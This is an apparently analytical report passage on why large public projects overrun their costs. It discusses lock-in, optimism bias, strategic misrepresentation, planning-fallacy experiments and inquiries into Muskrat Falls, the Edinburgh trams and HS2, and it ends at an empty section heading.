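Both models have to explain why a project goes ahead after its true cost is known. Lock-in explains this, because once the parties have committed themselves, stopping looks more costly than continuing.

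Suppose the estuary tunnel will bring benefits worth 1.8 billion, and during construction the engineers realise that it will cost 2.4 billion. Nobody should have started it, but the money already spent is gone either way, so finishing makes sense if the remaining cost is below 1.8 billion. Once the ministry has spent more than 0.6 billion, an honest reviewer should therefore recommend finishing. If cancelling the contracts would cost 0.2 billion, that point comes at 0.4 billion, a sixth of the final cost. After that, a perfectly accurate review can embarrass the promoter but shouldn't stop the tunnel, so the only deterrent left is the penalty for being caught.

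A promoter who understands this will hurry to start spending. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, cites the film director Elia Kazan, who wrote in his autobiography that he would quickly sign actors, build sets and start filming, so that the head of the studio could do little but shout.

Other parts of lock-in are psychological and political. Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010), in *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure*, list four signs of it: money or time already spent, a need to justify past decisions, escalating commitment, and the closing off of alternatives. They looked for these signs in two Dutch railways, the Betuweroute freight line and the HSL-South high-speed line. Parliament formally decided to build both in 1996, but the researchers place the point of no return in 1992, when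 the government opened a statutory planning procedure. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the cabinet had chosen this procedure for the Betuweroute partly because it made the decision harder to reverse. A commission began examining whether the Betuweroute was desirable and necessary only in 1994, and the line went ahead.

| Railway | Overrun from the formal decision (1996) | Overrun from the point of no return (1992) |
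|---|---|---|
| Betuweroute | 13 per cent | 65 per cent |
| HSL-South | 110 per cent | 404 per cent |

The evidence is suggestive but limited. The study examined two troubled projects for signs of lock-in but no comparison project that had avoided it, and it also found some signs of flexibility. On HSL-South, for instance, the government rewrote an unpopular plan.

Swedish records cover far more projects. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) followed every scheme that entered Sweden's national transport plan from 2010 onwards. Schemes are meant to pass three gates before construction, each requiring a new government decision. Costs rose by almost 60 per cent on average between a scheme first entering the plan and being ready to start. A minority of schemes with very large increases pulled the average up, and costs rose by 20 per cent or less for half of the schemes.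 By contrast, the 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022 cost on average only 4 per cent more than the estimate at the final go-ahead, with a median overrun of 1 per cent.

So the estimates are good by the last gate, but the choice has usually been made by then. Each revision of the plan normally drops only a few schemes, and often none. Eliasson argues that this also weakens everyone's reasons to save money. Project managers treat the first estimate as a sum to spend up to, and municipalities whose consent is needed can hold out for extras because they know that nobody will cancel the project.

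### What would tell the explanations apart

Lock-in can accompany any of the three explanations for low estimates. The explanations themselves differ in what they predict.

| Explanation | Prediction that the others don't share |
|---|---|
| Selection effect | Overruns grow as the funder picks a smaller share of the candidates, and estimates for rejected projects are slightly too high |
| Optimism bias | Estimates are too low even when the project has no rivals and the estimator gains nothing from approval, and they improve with quick, clear feedback |
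| Strategic misrepresentation | Estimates fall as the promoter's gain from approval rises, recover when the promoter must pay for overruns, and lie below what the promoter privately expects |

Flyvbjerg makes a more specific claim about the second and third rows. In a 2003 exchange in the *Harvard Business Review*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo blamed optimism for overruns, while Flyvbjerg blamed deliberate distortion. He and Kahneman later agreed that both occur and that which is stronger depends on the stakes. Flyvbjerg proposes that any bias in small projects that top managers ignore will come mainly from cognitive errors such as optimism, while bias in big, strategically important projects will come mainly from strategic misrepresentation, with optimism still present.

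The shading calculation gives the claim some support in theory, since a larger prize makes a given penalty matter less. Direct evidence is harder to find, and the most relevant comparison is between rail and road. In a study of 234 projects described by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a stated main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts in 25 per cent of rail projects and in no road projects. That fits the difference in how the United States funds the two, but the study covers traffic rather than cost, and compares types of project rather than sizes. Optimism would also produce a gap in the same direction, because roads are more common and their planners have more chances to learn. A proper test would compare large and small projects of one type and check the promoters' private estimates against their public ones. Interviews and inquiries, covered in a later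 section, have sometimes revealed such private estimates.

*Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals* (Parra López, 2026) examines projects whose appraisers are not their promoters. The World Bank and the Asian and Inter-American development banks appraise projects that borrowing governments propose and build, and they must review the results afterwards. Across 574 transport projects, economic returns after completion were about as high as forecast. World Bank roads had an average forecast return of 35.6 per cent and an average return after completion of 37.6 per cent. Costs still ran over by about 11 per cent per project, but traffic was on average somewhat higher than forecast. Parra López infers that the bias found elsewhere owes more to strategic misrepresentation than to psychology, because these appraisers have the same human psychology but don't sponsor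 the projects.

That inference is reasonable but uncertain. The banks write the completion reports themselves, about a year after the work ends, when most of the traffic figures are still forecasts. Their portfolios also contain few of the complex projects, such as high-speed railways, that overrun most. Weak selection may also explain the result. A project with a forecast return of 35 per cent easily clears a typical hurdle of 12 per cent, so the hurdle may reject few projects, and in Eliasson and Fosgerau's model weak selection produces little bias.

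Parra López also tested for deception. If appraisers had inflated forecast returns to get weak projects over the hurdle, the projects that narrowly cleared it should have fallen furthest short of their forecasts. Instead, World Bank roads that cleared it by two percentage points or less earned returns 60 per cent higher than forecast, on average, and the shortfalls were concentrated among projects with wide margins. Noisy estimates would produce this pattern, because the highest forecasts are the most likely to be too high. But the pattern doesn't prove that selection was at work, since noise would produce it even without selection, and dividing by a small forecast makes any improvement look larger.

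Eliasson and Fosgerau proposed a sharper test of selection. If forecast errors add to the true payoff, then among finished projects, those with the lowest actual payoffs should have the most inflated forecasts. A regression could check this, but they had no database of outcomes to run it on. The prediction about rejected projects is even harder to test, because nobody learns what those projects would have cost.

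The Swedish records fit none of the explanations neatly. Eliasson notes that the transport agency has little reason to understate costs, since its total budget doesn't depend on individual estimates. Outside promoters do have reasons, however, and the government sometimes orders projects into the plan before anyone has assessed them. The agency's late estimates are close to the final costs, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed optimism among its staff, though optimism can affect estimates more when a project is still barely defined. The most common cost change between entering the plan and being ready to start is close to zero, which suggests that early estimates give the most likely cost rather than the average, as in the log-normal calculation in the previous section.

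Eliasson concludes that nobody knows how much optimism contributes to overruns, and that it hardly matters because the remedy is always to reconsider projects when their costs rise and cancel the bad ones. Cancellation works against both honest and deliberate underestimates, because it corrects the first and makes the second less useful to a promoter. Adding a standard percentage to estimates works only against the honest ones, which become right on average. A promoter who knows that the funder will add 30 per cent, and who needs the total to stay at 130, will report 100.

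## Experiments on how people estimate their own work

Public projects seldom allow a clean test of optimism bias, because they compete with other projects and their estimators often gain from approval. Student coursework allows a cleaner one, and much of the evidence on unintended optimism comes from it.

### The inside view and the outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information for forecasting. Singular information describes the case at hand, such as a novel's plot and author. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of recent novels. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when it is limited and neglect distributional information even when they have it. Planners who do this are said to take the inside view.

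The inside view tends to produce low estimates because a building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but many are possible. If ten independent mishaps each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will happen, and people judge such combined odds poorly by intuition. Kahneman and Tversky thought that adding an allowance for slippage rarely helps enough, because the adjusted figure stays too close to the original. They recommended asking "how long do such projects usually last?" without trying to guess how this one might fail. That question is the outside view, and it became the basis of reference class forecasting. A later section covers that method's record as public policy.

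They also noticed that the wording of a question can prompt either view. People who are asked what a new product will cost start listing its components, while people who are asked by what percentage it will exceed its budget may think of other products that went over theirs.

They offered this as a suggestion and said that nobody had systematically tested their corrective procedure. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells their best-known illustration, a story about Kahneman himself. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had needed from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and rated the present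 team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

The expert had given an estimate like everyone else's despite knowing facts that contradicted it. One story can't show how common this is, but it gave experimenters something specific to look for.

### Late theses and computer assignments

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. The students' best estimates averaged 34 days, but they took 55.5 on average, not counting four who still hadn't submitted two semesters later. The researchers also asked for a date assuming that everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those estimates averaged 49 days, and fewer than half of the students submitted by their own worst-case date.

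The skew in honest estimates, described earlier, can't explain this result, because it shouldn't make people miss a worst-case date half the time. Still, students who predicted a later date tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77), so a supervisor could have used the predictions to rank students by when they would probably finish, but not to schedule their examinations.

A second study covered everyday jobs such as essays and bicycle repairs. Students expected these jobs to take five or six days, but they took nine to eleven. Selection may explain part of this gap, as in the models in the previous section. The researchers asked for tasks that students intended to finish within a week, so students were most likely to name tasks whose estimates were accidentally short. The study also tested whether students were trying to impress the experimenter. Half of them knew that the researchers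 would check their accuracy, and they were just as optimistic as the rest. Students also seemed to believe their forecasts. On average, they were 74 per cent certain of finishing their academic tasks on time, but they finished 37 per cent of them on time.

Social pressure may still play a part. A discussion of *planning fallacy*, a page on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes a summary of an experiment in which anonymous predictions showed no optimism. This evidence is third-hand, but if it holds up, some of what psychologists call the planning fallacy is people shading their forecasts toward what others want to hear.

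To find out why students disregarded their own past delays, Buehler and colleagues asked another group to think aloud while predicting when they would finish. On average, 71 per cent of a student's remarks described how the work would go, 3 per cent mentioned possible problems and 1 per cent mentioned past problems. When asked, the students could remember being late. But independent raters judged that the students blamed temporary, one-off causes more for their own lateness than for a friend's.

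The next experiment is the cleanest of the five, because the researchers set the task themselves and a computer recorded when each student finished. The task was an hour-long computer tutorial, due in one or two weeks. Some students predicted their finishing time without any prompt. Others first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group also worked out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and described how that might happen. In the last experiment, 123 other students predicted when the unprompted group would finish.

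| Who predicted | Predicted (days) | Actual (days) | Average error, early or late (days) | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 29 per cent |
| Students who recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 38 per cent |
| Students who also applied the past to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 60 per cent |
| Observers of the unprompted students | 8.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 68 per cent |

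Recalling the past did almost nothing by itself. When students applied it to the new task, their forecasts were no longer too optimistic on average, but individual forecasts were no more accurate than before. Some students had become too pessimistic, and their errors cancelled out those of students who were still too optimistic. This helps a funder with a hundred projects, because the total comes out right, but it is much less help to someone planning one tunnel.

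Observers overestimated how long the students would take by more than the students had underestimated it. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, compared with 2 per cent of the students, and observers were about four times as likely to think of possible problems. But the record was a poor guide, because the students had reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, and they finished this assignment several days before. The outside view depends on past cases being similar to the present one, and in this experiment they weren't.

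### Incentives, observers and smaller pieces

Rewards for speed can make people's time predictions less accurate. In one experiment, researchers offered some participants money for being among the fastest at folding paper figures. These participants predicted shorter times than the others but took about as long.

Rewards for accuracy have less predictable effects. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* assumes that people enjoy expecting a task to be easy, and reports that paying for accurate predictions reduces the fallacy. But in another experiment, participants who could earn up to four dollars for accurately predicting their own time overestimated it, and their predictions were less accurate than those of unpaid participants. Both results can be true, because payment can reduce optimism by making people overestimate. People at work can also adjust the job to fit the forecast. When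 project leaders were rewarded by their employer for accurate predictions, they raised their estimates, and productivity fell until the work took as long as they had predicted.

In other experiments, outsiders did not consistently predict better than the people doing the work. Several studies of software development found that developers predicted their own work more accurately than other people's and were no more optimistic about it. In a study of people learning to use voicemail, highly experienced observers expected beginners to learn even faster than the beginners themselves expected. Outsiders seem better at judging how uncertain a forecast is. Software developers who could see records of past accuracy remained overconfident about their own tasks, while colleagues using the same records were much more realistic.

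In experiments, people who list the parts of a task usually predict longer times, although Kahneman and Tversky's argument suggests that thinking about the parts misleads planners. In one experiment, people estimated that they would need eight and a half minutes on average to reformat a document, while those reminded about the italics and special characters estimated 13. Separate estimates for each part also tend to add up to more than a single estimate for the whole task. This makes estimates more accurate when people are underestimating. In one experiment on office tasks, estimates for the whole were 13 to 26 per cent too low, and estimates by part were at most 8 per cent too low. In another, the estimates for the whole were already slightly too high, and splitting the work made them worse.

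A planner who splits a project into tasks and adds up their most likely times can also underestimate the total, even if each estimate is right. Suppose the time for a task follows a log-normal distribution, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of that time. The average time is then $e^{1.5\sigma^2}$ times the most likely time, or about 1.45 times if $\sigma$ is 0.5. If a project has ten such tasks in a row, each most likely to take 10 days, the planner's total is 100 days, but the project will take 145 on average. Each task has nearly a one in three chance of finishing within 10 days, but if the tasks are independent, the project has only about a 2 per cent chance of finishing within 100.

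Imagining what could go wrong, the idea behind a project's risk register, has a poor record of making estimates more realistic. At least two experiments found no improvement, and people who had to list many reasons for failure sometimes became more optimistic, perhaps because struggling to find the last few made failure seem unlikely. Asking for a best case first worked better in one study of software professionals, raising their estimates of the most likely time by 30 per cent, which was more realistic in that setting.

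### Short tasks and contrary findings

People often underestimate how long their work will take, but far from always. *Backward planning*, which tests whether planning from the finish back to the start makes predictions more realistic, cites studies that found underestimates in personal, academic and work tasks. People predicted too little time in 25 of 35 comparisons tallied from published experiments. But a broader review that also covered professional work found no general tendency to underestimate or overestimate.

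Task length explains much of the disagreement. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) tested tasks lasting from 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks under 2 minutes and underestimate that of longer ones. The broader review found a similar pattern in software, where estimates for small jobs showed no optimism or even some pessimism, while projects of at least 100 working hours took a median of 20 per cent longer than predicted. Laboratory tasks also allow few of the surprises that delay real ones.

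Roy and Christenfeld found the same pattern when people remembered how long a task had taken. This offers a different explanation from Kahneman and Tversky's, because people may consult their experience but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. If so, planners need written records, because recalling past projects won't correct their estimates.

Comparing large jobs with small ones can also mislead. Suppose several equally skilled workers each predict 100 hours for the same job, and by luck some take 80 hours and others 120. An analyst who measures job size by hours taken will find that "large" jobs overran and "small" ones came in early, although all the jobs were identical. In a set of 13 studies, all seven that measured size this way found that larger tasks were more underestimated, while those that used predicted size found little or no such effect. Some of the effect is real,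 since it also appears in experiments where the researchers set the size, such as by giving people thicker or thinner stacks of paper to count. But those tasks are too small to extrapolate from safely to a project like a railway.

### From a thesis to a ministry's budget

The tutorial experiment shows that people can underestimate their own work even when there is no selection effect and they have almost nothing to gain. It also weakens the 2002 argument that promoters would have learned from experience, so optimism can't be the main cause of overruns. Kahneman and Lovallo questioned whether promoters would learn in their exchange with Flyvbjerg, and the experiments mostly support them. Students ignored their own records even just after describing them, and software developers who got feedback on their predictions in a training programme became no more accurate than those who didn't.

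However, the students were mostly predicting when they would get round to a task. The tutorial took an hour whether they did it on Tuesday or Friday, so finishing later than predicted did them no harm. Buehler and colleagues similarly note that students had little to lose from optimism as long as they met the deadline. A tunnel project that runs late has to keep paying its workforce every week, so the delay adds to its cost.

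Estimates in organisations also cover bigger teams and may be made by groups. In one experiment, pairs building a Lego model predicted 23 minutes of total labour and needed 36, while teams of four predicted 30 and needed 53, because they spent more time coordinating. Outside judges did worse, expecting four people to need less total labour than two. Discussion can make estimates better or worse. Students estimating in groups were more optimistic than students estimating alone, but software professionals gave higher and more realistic estimates after discussing a project in small groups than they had alone.

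Ministries often get their estimates from consultants who will not build the project. Buehler and colleagues would class these consultants as observers, and the observers in their experiments were too cautious. If consultants' estimates still come out low, the planning fallacy in its strict sense, optimism about one's own task, is unlikely to be the whole reason. Flyvbjerg argues that experiments find cognitive bias because they have low stakes and no politics, so few other causes are present. He adds that power may increase the bias, citing research in which people who felt powerful were more optimistic about risks.

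Pressure from above can also distort an estimate without anyone lying. Researchers asked software professionals to estimate a job and told some of them what the customer expected, with instructions to disregard it. The median estimate was 160 hours among those given no figure, 300 among those told 800, 100 among those told 40, and 60 among those told an absurd 4. In similar studies, professionals said the customer's figure had affected them only slightly or not at all. Something similar may have happened when a Norwegian public agency invited bids for a software project and announced a budget of 25 million euros. The bids came in close to that figure, but the project cost about 80 million before the agency cancelled it.

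When a minister announces a tunnel at 1.0 billion before anyone has designed it, the engineers who later produce the formal estimate have all heard the number. They may sincerely believe an estimate that is too low because a politician chose the figure it started from. (Whether an AI planner would be influenced in the same way is a question for the tests described later.)

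## Interviews and public inquiries: what insiders knew and what reviewers could do

Records of finished projects can't show whether an engineer believed a low estimate or knew it was too low, because the number is the same either way. Researchers have tried to find out by interviewing planners without naming them, and public inquiries have tried by reading internal documents and questioning witnesses.

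### What planners admitted

Martin Wachs, an American scholar of transport planning, gave the best-known accounts in *When Planners Lie with Numbers* (1989) and *Ethics and Advocacy in Forecasting for Public Policy* (1990). He had talked to officials, consultants and planners who worked on proposals for urban railways in the United States. They described superiors who sent forecasts back for revision until the costs looked low enough, and the passenger numbers high enough, to win federal money.

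Flyvbjerg and the Danish consultancy COWI heard much the same from planners and consultants in Britain, whom they interviewed for *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (2004), a guide they wrote for the Department for Transport. One local planner told them, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", but said it was hard to tell councillors because high costs reduce the chances of national funding. Another interviewee said of the approval process, "It's all about passing the test".

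The incentive model described earlier predicts that a promoter's published estimate will be lower than what the promoter privately expects, and these planners said this happened. But the interviewees are anonymous, so nobody can compare the private figures with the published ones or ask the planners' superiors for their version. Planners whose projects overran also have a motive to remember having expected it. Still, the planners were admitting to something that reflects badly on them, and people in two countries with different funding systems described the same pressure. The interviews are good evidence that some planners knowingly understated costs, but they can't show how many did or how much of the average overrun comes from it.

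### Muskrat Falls and the Edinburgh trams

Statutory inquiries can compel witnesses and documents, which makes their findings about who knew what much stronger than an anonymous interview.

The clearest finding of concealment comes from a Canadian inquiry into the Muskrat Falls hydroelectric dam. Nalcor Energy, a company owned by the province of Newfoundland and Labrador, built the dam and the lines to carry its power to the island of Newfoundland. The province approved the project in December 2012 at 6.2 billion Canadian dollars, before financing costs. By the time Justice Richard LeBlanc delivered the inquiry's report, *Muskrat Falls: A Misguided Project* (2020), the forecast had risen 63 per cent in cash terms, to 10.1 billion.

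LeBlanc found that Nalcor had left about 500 million dollars of known risk out of the approved estimate and had published a schedule that its own risk analysis showed it was very unlikely to meet. He also found that Nalcor had concealed unfavourable information about cost and risk from the government and the public. The government was also at fault, because it had favoured the project from early on and lacked the expertise to question Nalcor. In 2012 the province's utilities regulator had declined to endorse the project because the figures it received were incomplete and out of date. The government approved the project without asking the regulator to examine newer figures.

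The omitted risk allowance was only about an eighth of the later increase, so hiding it can't explain most of the overrun.

Edinburgh's council approved a tram line from the airport to the waterfront on a budget of £545 million, but the line that opened in 2014 was shorter and cost £776 million. In his 2023 report, Lord Hardie, the judge who chaired the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry, put most of the blame on TIE, the company the council had set up to deliver the trams. He also criticised council officials and Scottish ministers. Councillors had approved the main construction contract believing that nearly all of the price was fixed, but its terms let the builders charge more as unfinished designs changed. Ministers were paying most of the bill, yet they had withdrawn Transport Scotland, the national agency with the relevant expertise, from overseeing the project. Hardie recommended that ministers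 consider legal penalties for people who knowingly put false statements in reports to councillors.

In both cases, the documents establish what the estimate left out and what the contract said. The findings about intent are less certain because they depend on a judge's reading of emails and testimony, and Nalcor's former executives denied hiding anything.

### HS2 on one price basis

HS2, the high-speed railway under construction between London and the West Midlands, is Britain's most reviewed project. *Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review* (Stewart, 2025) examined how the Department for Transport and HS2 Ltd, the state-owned company building the line, had run it. The Cabinet Office's *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector* (2026), known as the Lovegrove Review, then considered what civil servants should have noticed. Neither was a statutory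 inquiry, so both relied on documents that officials supplied and on people who agreed to talk.

Public discussion of HS2's costs mixes up figures that cover different railways and use different prices. The government's 2012 figure of £32.7 billion covered a whole network, including lines to Manchester and Leeds, in 2011 prices. In May 2026 the Transport Secretary gave the Commons a range of £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion for the London to Birmingham line alone. According to the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026), that range counts spending up to September 2025 in the prices of the time and only future spending in 2025 prices, although the Department for Transport's *HS2 reset* records the statement that it was "priced in 2025".

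The Cabinet Office review gives the published estimates for Phase 1, the London to West Midlands line, in 2019 prices. Each estimate is the upper limit at the time and includes contingency.

| Year | Upper estimate (£ billion, 2019 prices) | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 20.5 | Earliest estimate in the series |
| 2013 | 26.8 | The bill to authorise the line goes to Parliament |
| 2020 | 44.6 | Ministers give the final go-ahead |
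| 2023 | 54 | Top of the department's own range |
| 2024 | 66 | Top of HS2 Ltd's interim range |
| 2026 | 82.2 | Top of the new official range |

The careless comparison of £32.7 billion with £102.7 billion understates the increase, because the upper estimate has quadrupled since 2012. The formal decision to build, in 2020, came with three figures: HS2 Ltd's best single estimate of £35 billion, a £40 billion target that the department set for HS2 Ltd and considered a P50 budget, and a total of £44.6 billion that the government allowed as a P75 budget. The new estimate ranges from £70.9 billion to £82.2 billion in 2019 prices.

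| Baseline in 2020 | £ billion | Overrun at the low end | Overrun at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 35 | 103 per cent | 135 per cent |
| Target (P50) | 40 | 77 per cent | 106 per cent |
| Full budget (P75) | 44.6 | 59 per cent | 84 per cent |

These are still forecasts, since the full line isn't due to open until between 2040 and 2043. But HS2 already differs from the Swedish schemes described earlier, whose costs rose mostly before the final go-ahead and hardly at all after it. HS2's upper estimate rose by 66 per cent between 2013 and 2020, then by another 84 per cent.

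HS2 Ltd has broken down the cost increase from £44.6 billion to the £93.2 billion it now aims for. The two figures use different price bases, so the increase includes inflation. HS2 Ltd attributes 34 per cent of the increase to inflation, 32 per cent to underestimation, 23 per cent to inefficient work and 11 per cent to changes in scope. The National Audit Office reproduced these shares without auditing them. HS2 Ltd defines "scope change" as necessary work that the original scope missed, which Flyvbjerg would call underestimation. Counted that way, underestimation accounts for 43 per cent of the increase and about two thirds of the part that isn't inflation.

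### Who checked HS2, and who heard from them

Few public projects have had as many reviewers as HS2. Stewart describes three "lines of defence" at HS2 Ltd: the teams doing the work, the company's own assurance staff, and independent reviewers. Other parts of government added their own reviewers.

| Reviewer | Reported to | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| HS2 Ltd's assurance staff | HS2 Ltd's management | They checked how the teams produced the figures more than the figures themselves |
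| Independent Assurance Panel | HS2 Ltd's board or its audit committee | Mostly middling ratings with caveats; it isn't clear that the caveats changed decisions |
| Project representative, a small team of outside experts | Department for Transport | Monthly reports, and a backlog of recommendations that nobody had acted on |
| Government Internal Audit Agency | HS2 Ltd and the department | It flagged some relevant problems but missed the major ones in cost and schedule |
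| Infrastructure and Projects Authority, NISTA's predecessor | The official in charge of the project | HS2 Ltd did not always see its reports in full |

The Treasury's major-projects panel, the National Audit Office and the Public Accounts Committee also examined the railway, and ministers commissioned further reviews. When Stewart began work in September 2024, at least four other reviews overlapped with his own.

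In May 2016 the Cabinet Secretary, Jeremy Heywood, gave the Chancellor an early warning about the cost of HS2 in a note copied to the Prime Minister and the Transport Secretary. The note, *HS2*, became public ten years later, when the Cabinet Office released it under the Freedom of Information Act in *Cabinet Secretary 2016 HS2* (2026). Heywood reported that a study for the Treasury had found the later phase of HS2 almost 50 per cent more expensive per kilometre than high-speed railways in comparable countries. Phase 1 also looked expensive. To placate residents along the route, planners had increased the length of tunnel from 20 to 48 kilometres and sunk the track about 8 metres into the ground, compared with a typical 3 metres in Europe.

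Heywood also criticised HS2 Ltd for building up its cost estimates from the parts and paying little attention to what similar projects had cost, an approach known as the inside view. He still advised the department to invite bids for the main construction contracts, partly because tunnels and viaducts, where comparisons were possible, now cost about the same as elsewhere. Comparable data were not readily available for earthworks, which made up about a quarter of the civil engineering cost.

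The note shows that Heywood could find savings of only £0.7 billion to £1.25 billion on Phase 1, because the bill before Parliament had fixed most of the route. A follow-up note, the Cabinet Office's *HS2 Periodic Update*, identified savings of over £6 billion on the later phase, whose design was less settled.

The note also offers a rare chance to compare what ministers heard in private with the official budget. Heywood put the cost of Phase 1 at £25.7 billion, 4 per cent above the budget of £24.7 billion. Nothing in the note suggests that ministers had a much higher secret estimate. But it treats the most likely cost and the P50 cost as the same, although the most likely cost is usually lower when overruns are skewed.

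### The decision in early 2020

By 2019 it was clear that Phase 1 would exceed its budget, and the government asked Douglas Oakervee, a former chair of HS2 Ltd, to review the whole scheme. Oakervee and almost all of his panel recommended building it in full. In a dissenting report published in January 2020, the panel's vice chair, Lord Berkeley, doubted the costs, the schedule and HS2 Ltd's ability to manage the work. Officials sent their final advice to the Prime Minister, the Chancellor and the Transport Secretary on 21 January. The three agreed to proceed, the government announced the decision on 11 February, and HS2 Ltd received its formal notice in March.

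The officials told ministers that they could not be confident costs would stop rising, but the Cabinet Office review criticises how they described the risk. They wrote that the budget could absorb the cost increases seen in 70 to 75 per cent of comparable projects, which implied that ministers need worry only if HS2 turned out like the worst quarter. The reviewer concluded that the information was not good enough to make such a comparison reliably, and recommended that officials describe their confidence in plain words, as intelligence agencies do.

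It was a warning sign that HS2's budget allowed for less than the average rail overrun. The target was 14 per cent above the best estimate, and the full budget, which was supposed to be enough in three cases out of four, was 27 per cent above it. Stewart cites an average overrun of 39 per cent for rail projects, and the average in the 2002 sample was 45 per cent. The department may have chosen a smaller margin because it measured other projects' overruns from a later stage, when estimates are firmer. But HS2's design had not reached that stage. Designers had apparently completed about 4 per cent of it when the bill went to Parliament in 2013, and Stewart found it still too immature when HS2 Ltd signed the main contracts.

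Officials also advised only on whether to proceed, and left out the option of delaying construction to seek a different design or better contract terms. The Cabinet Office reviewer thinks they probably assumed that Oakervee had dealt with the alternatives.

The accounting officer's test, described in the first section, did not stop the project either. The department published four assessments in 2019, and all concluded that spending could continue without a written direction from a minister. Phase 1 was not feasible within its existing budget, but the government was already deciding whether to set a new one. Phase 1 was also poor value by itself, but government policy was to build the later phases too, and the phases together passed the value test. Phase 1's value therefore depended on later phases whose designs were much less mature, and the government cancelled those phases in October 2023.

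The reviews don't accuse anyone of lying. The Cabinet Office reviewer found no reason to doubt the civil servants' integrity. Stewart comes closer to the planners' accounts, describing a "desire to present an 'affordable cost'" to get the project through its approvals. Stewart says the baseline costs in the main contracts were reduced to what people thought was affordable, while the risks the government kept went up. This could have happened whether the estimators were cynical or were sincere but under pressure.

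### Why work went on

Once construction began, bad news came every year. In autumn 2022, HS2 Ltd wrote to the department that it could not stay within its target. A year later it said the cost would probably exceed the full budget. In April 2024 the department declared HS2 Ltd in default of its performance agreement. In June 2024 HS2 Ltd's board received an interim range of £54 billion to £66 billion in 2019 prices, and in December the department told Parliament that it did not consider these figures accurate or reliable. They proved too low, since even the low end of the 2026 range is higher.

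Stewart found that people at every level put schedule ahead of cost. They expected delay to add costs, ministers wanted to keep the project moving, and supporters feared that a pause would lead to cancellation. The contracts also tied more of the builders' incentive pay to schedule than to cost. Rising costs wiped out the cost incentive early on, and after that the builders earned more as they spent more.

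The National Audit Office reports two calculations that show lock-in at full scale. Had the department known today's costs when work began in 2020, it would have expected benefits of only 30 to 40 pence for each pound spent, which it classes as poor value. In May 2026 it calculated that finishing the line would return between £1.50 and £6.40 for each further pound. The second figure leaves out the money already spent, as Treasury rules require, and counts the avoided costs of cancelling, such as making the land safe again. Both calculations can be right, which means that an honest reviewer with perfect information should have rejected the project in 2020 and approved its completion in 2026.

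Alexander (2026), in *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament*, records that the government accepted the new cost and schedule from HS2 Ltd's chief executive, Mark Wild. Parliament can now influence the project mainly by asking questions. For its inquiry *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026), the Public Accounts Committee called Wild and two senior officials to a hearing on 14 September 2026. Its subjects included whether running the trains more slowly would save money now but reduce later benefits.

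### How the checks failed

HS2 Ltd supplied most of the information that officials and ministers used. The department, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office tested its estimates with consultants' help, but those estimates were built on the company's own data. HS2 Ltd's estimate, in turn, depended too heavily on what its contractors submitted. Each layer could catch errors of method but had few independent facts. An AI reviewer that reads only the project's own files would have the same weakness. Outside evidence was available, such as the cost of foreign railways, and Heywood had asked for more use of it in 2016. At Muskrat Falls, the regulator noticed that its data were out of date but could do little more than say so.

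The Independent Assurance Panel reviewed the main civil engineering contracts eight times before HS2 Ltd awarded them and once afterwards, when it looked at design costs. It therefore did most of its reviewing while the estimates rested on an unfinished design, and did little as the true costs emerged. Nobody systematically checked whether HS2 Ltd had dealt with the panel's earlier caveats.

Until the final go-ahead, no official from the Treasury or the department sat on HS2 Ltd's board as a director. Both later had representatives there. Stewart was told that these representatives were useful but judged that they had influence without power. The 2024 default notice brought closer supervision, but HS2 Ltd went on building. The Cabinet Office review concluded that the government had not considered replacing the company's leaders as fully as it should have, partly because it feared losing time.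 It recommended that before officials sign a contract, they work out what leverage they will lose by signing.

**Mixed roles**

The department hired the project representative in 2016 mainly to provide assurance, then gave more weight to advice when it put the job out to tender again in 2022. The team also advised HS2 Ltd on renegotiating its main contracts, which Stewart found surprising. There were protocols for conflicts of interest, but the team was in effect advising a company it also monitored. Similarly, project teams couldn't tell whether the Infrastructure and Projects Authority was there to help or to inspect, so they treated it as an inspector and told it less.

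Unwelcome news often did not reach decision-makers clearly. In 2019 a member of HS2 Ltd's board described the data in the board's papers as "a veil behind which less good news becomes difficult to assess", and a further board review in 2021 found the papers still unwieldy. Independent reviewers softened their messages by giving ratings such as "reasonable" with caveats, which sound like approval to a busy reader. Stewart also thinks the constant threat of cancellation discouraged people from sharing bad news. The gap in knowledge was wider in Edinburgh, where officials had not properly explained the main risk of a contract before councillors voted on it.

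Better information would not have fixed everything. Several internal and external reviews reported that HS2 Ltd's commercial and delivery teams were too weak for the job. These warnings were received, but nobody acted on them, which Stewart calls a significant omission. This was partly because hiring a senior person took six months or more, and government approval of the salary often added another six.

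### What inquiries can't show

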